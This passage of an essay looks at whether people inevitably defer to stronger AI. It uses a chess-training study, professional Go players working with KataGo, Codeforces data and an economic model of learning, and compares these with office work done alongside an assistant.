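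The students' behaviour somewhat supports the inevitability view. They asked for the best move about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They knew this was bad for them, and one said the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Being a stronger player didn't reduce the harm to learning. Having spent more hours a week on chess before the study did, but those students still learned less than similar students without the button.

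The button didn't make anyone worse at chess, however. Both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. Those members may have been less keen, so the comparison can't show how much the training helped, but neither group showed the decline in skill that premise 4 predicts.

### Why players keep practising

Professionals have improved despite having access to much stronger programs than these students had. The most plausible reason is that they must regularly play without one. Tournament organisers ban help from programs during games and penalise players who cheat. A professional who relies on KataGo in training instead of thinking for herself will therefore lose to players who didn't, usually within hours of starting a game.

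People also play because they enjoy it. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that they spent more than 90% of their time playing games, although structured practice improved their play much more efficiently. Letting a program choose the moves would defeat the purpose of playing. Players who want to improve get unusually clear feedback, since they know who won and can use a program to see at once which move lost the game.

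None of this depends on how the program behaves. KataGo would show its best move during a title match just as it does in training. Organisers ban programs during matches and enforce the ban, the rules determine who won, and the players motivate themselves. The history of professional Go is therefore evidence that people can keep their judgment alongside a far better machine, but not that the machine's good behaviour protects them.

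For comparison, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that doesn't restrict AI, and identified those who had also qualified for contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users who hadn't qualified for these contests, those who showed stronger traces after ChatGPT's release improved slightly more slowly, about 6% less than average. Among those who had qualified, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

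But solving problems on the first attempt can also be a sign of skill, and Yao's explanation is that the contests *select* people who practise properly. If so, a ban shows who has kept their skills but may not lead anyone to keep them. The Turkish students also faced an exam without AI, and many still copied answers while practising. An approaching test seems to help mainly when people care enough about it to change how they practise.

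### Deferring to the program after the game

After a game, players and commentators defer heavily to the program. The Korea Times wrote of Shin Jin-seo's final win that his chances "never dropped below 95 percent", a figure based on a program's evaluation of every move. The Korea Baduk Association official told 세계일보 that people used to think the best way to learn was to play a professional and review the game together, but that AI has completely changed how Go is taught. A long-standing study group of professionals has faded because its members can study with AI instead.

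아시아투데이's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간* reports that Shin Jin-seo used to prefer fighting but tried to become more like the AI, though he warns players against giving up their own style altogether. Lee Sedol is less happy about the change. In a chess forum reply to smatovic's *Article* (2026), the user towforce quotes a magazine feature in which Lee says that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

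Commentators are usually right to defer to KataGo about which move is best, because one who disagrees with it is probably wrong. But its winning percentages are a poor guide to how hard a position is for a human, so a commentator who only reads them out can miss how much could still go wrong. In the first game of the July match, Shin Jin-seo's estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99% when he made the mistake that lost him the game.

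Professional players therefore aren't the strongest evidence that deference isn't inevitable, because the rules stop them from consulting a better machine during a game. They usually do consult one when analyzing games, where it is allowed. The chess students could ask for the best move at any time, and they asked more and more often.

### Work without these rules

The office worker's employer wants a correct reading of the contract and doesn't care whether she produced it alone. Nobody forbids her from using her assistant, and a client might reasonably complain if she refused to. She may never learn whether the answer was right, and she may not want to get better at reading contracts.

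An employer could test a worker without her AI assistant, as a chess game tests a player without an engine, but the test would take time away from her work. A chess player needs no extra time for this, because playing unaided games is what she already does.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a related problem, in which a researcher chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed but stops her from learning by doing the work. If immediate rewards are tempting and self-control is hard, AI can leave her worse off even if she never uses it. In other cases, it can increase the skill she acquires.

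The chess students seem to have felt this drawback. When asked what kind of training they would want in future, 40% of those with the button chose training with no tips, which was the most popular answer. Tournament players don't have to resist help during a game because it is banned, but the office worker would have to resist it every time she opened a contract.
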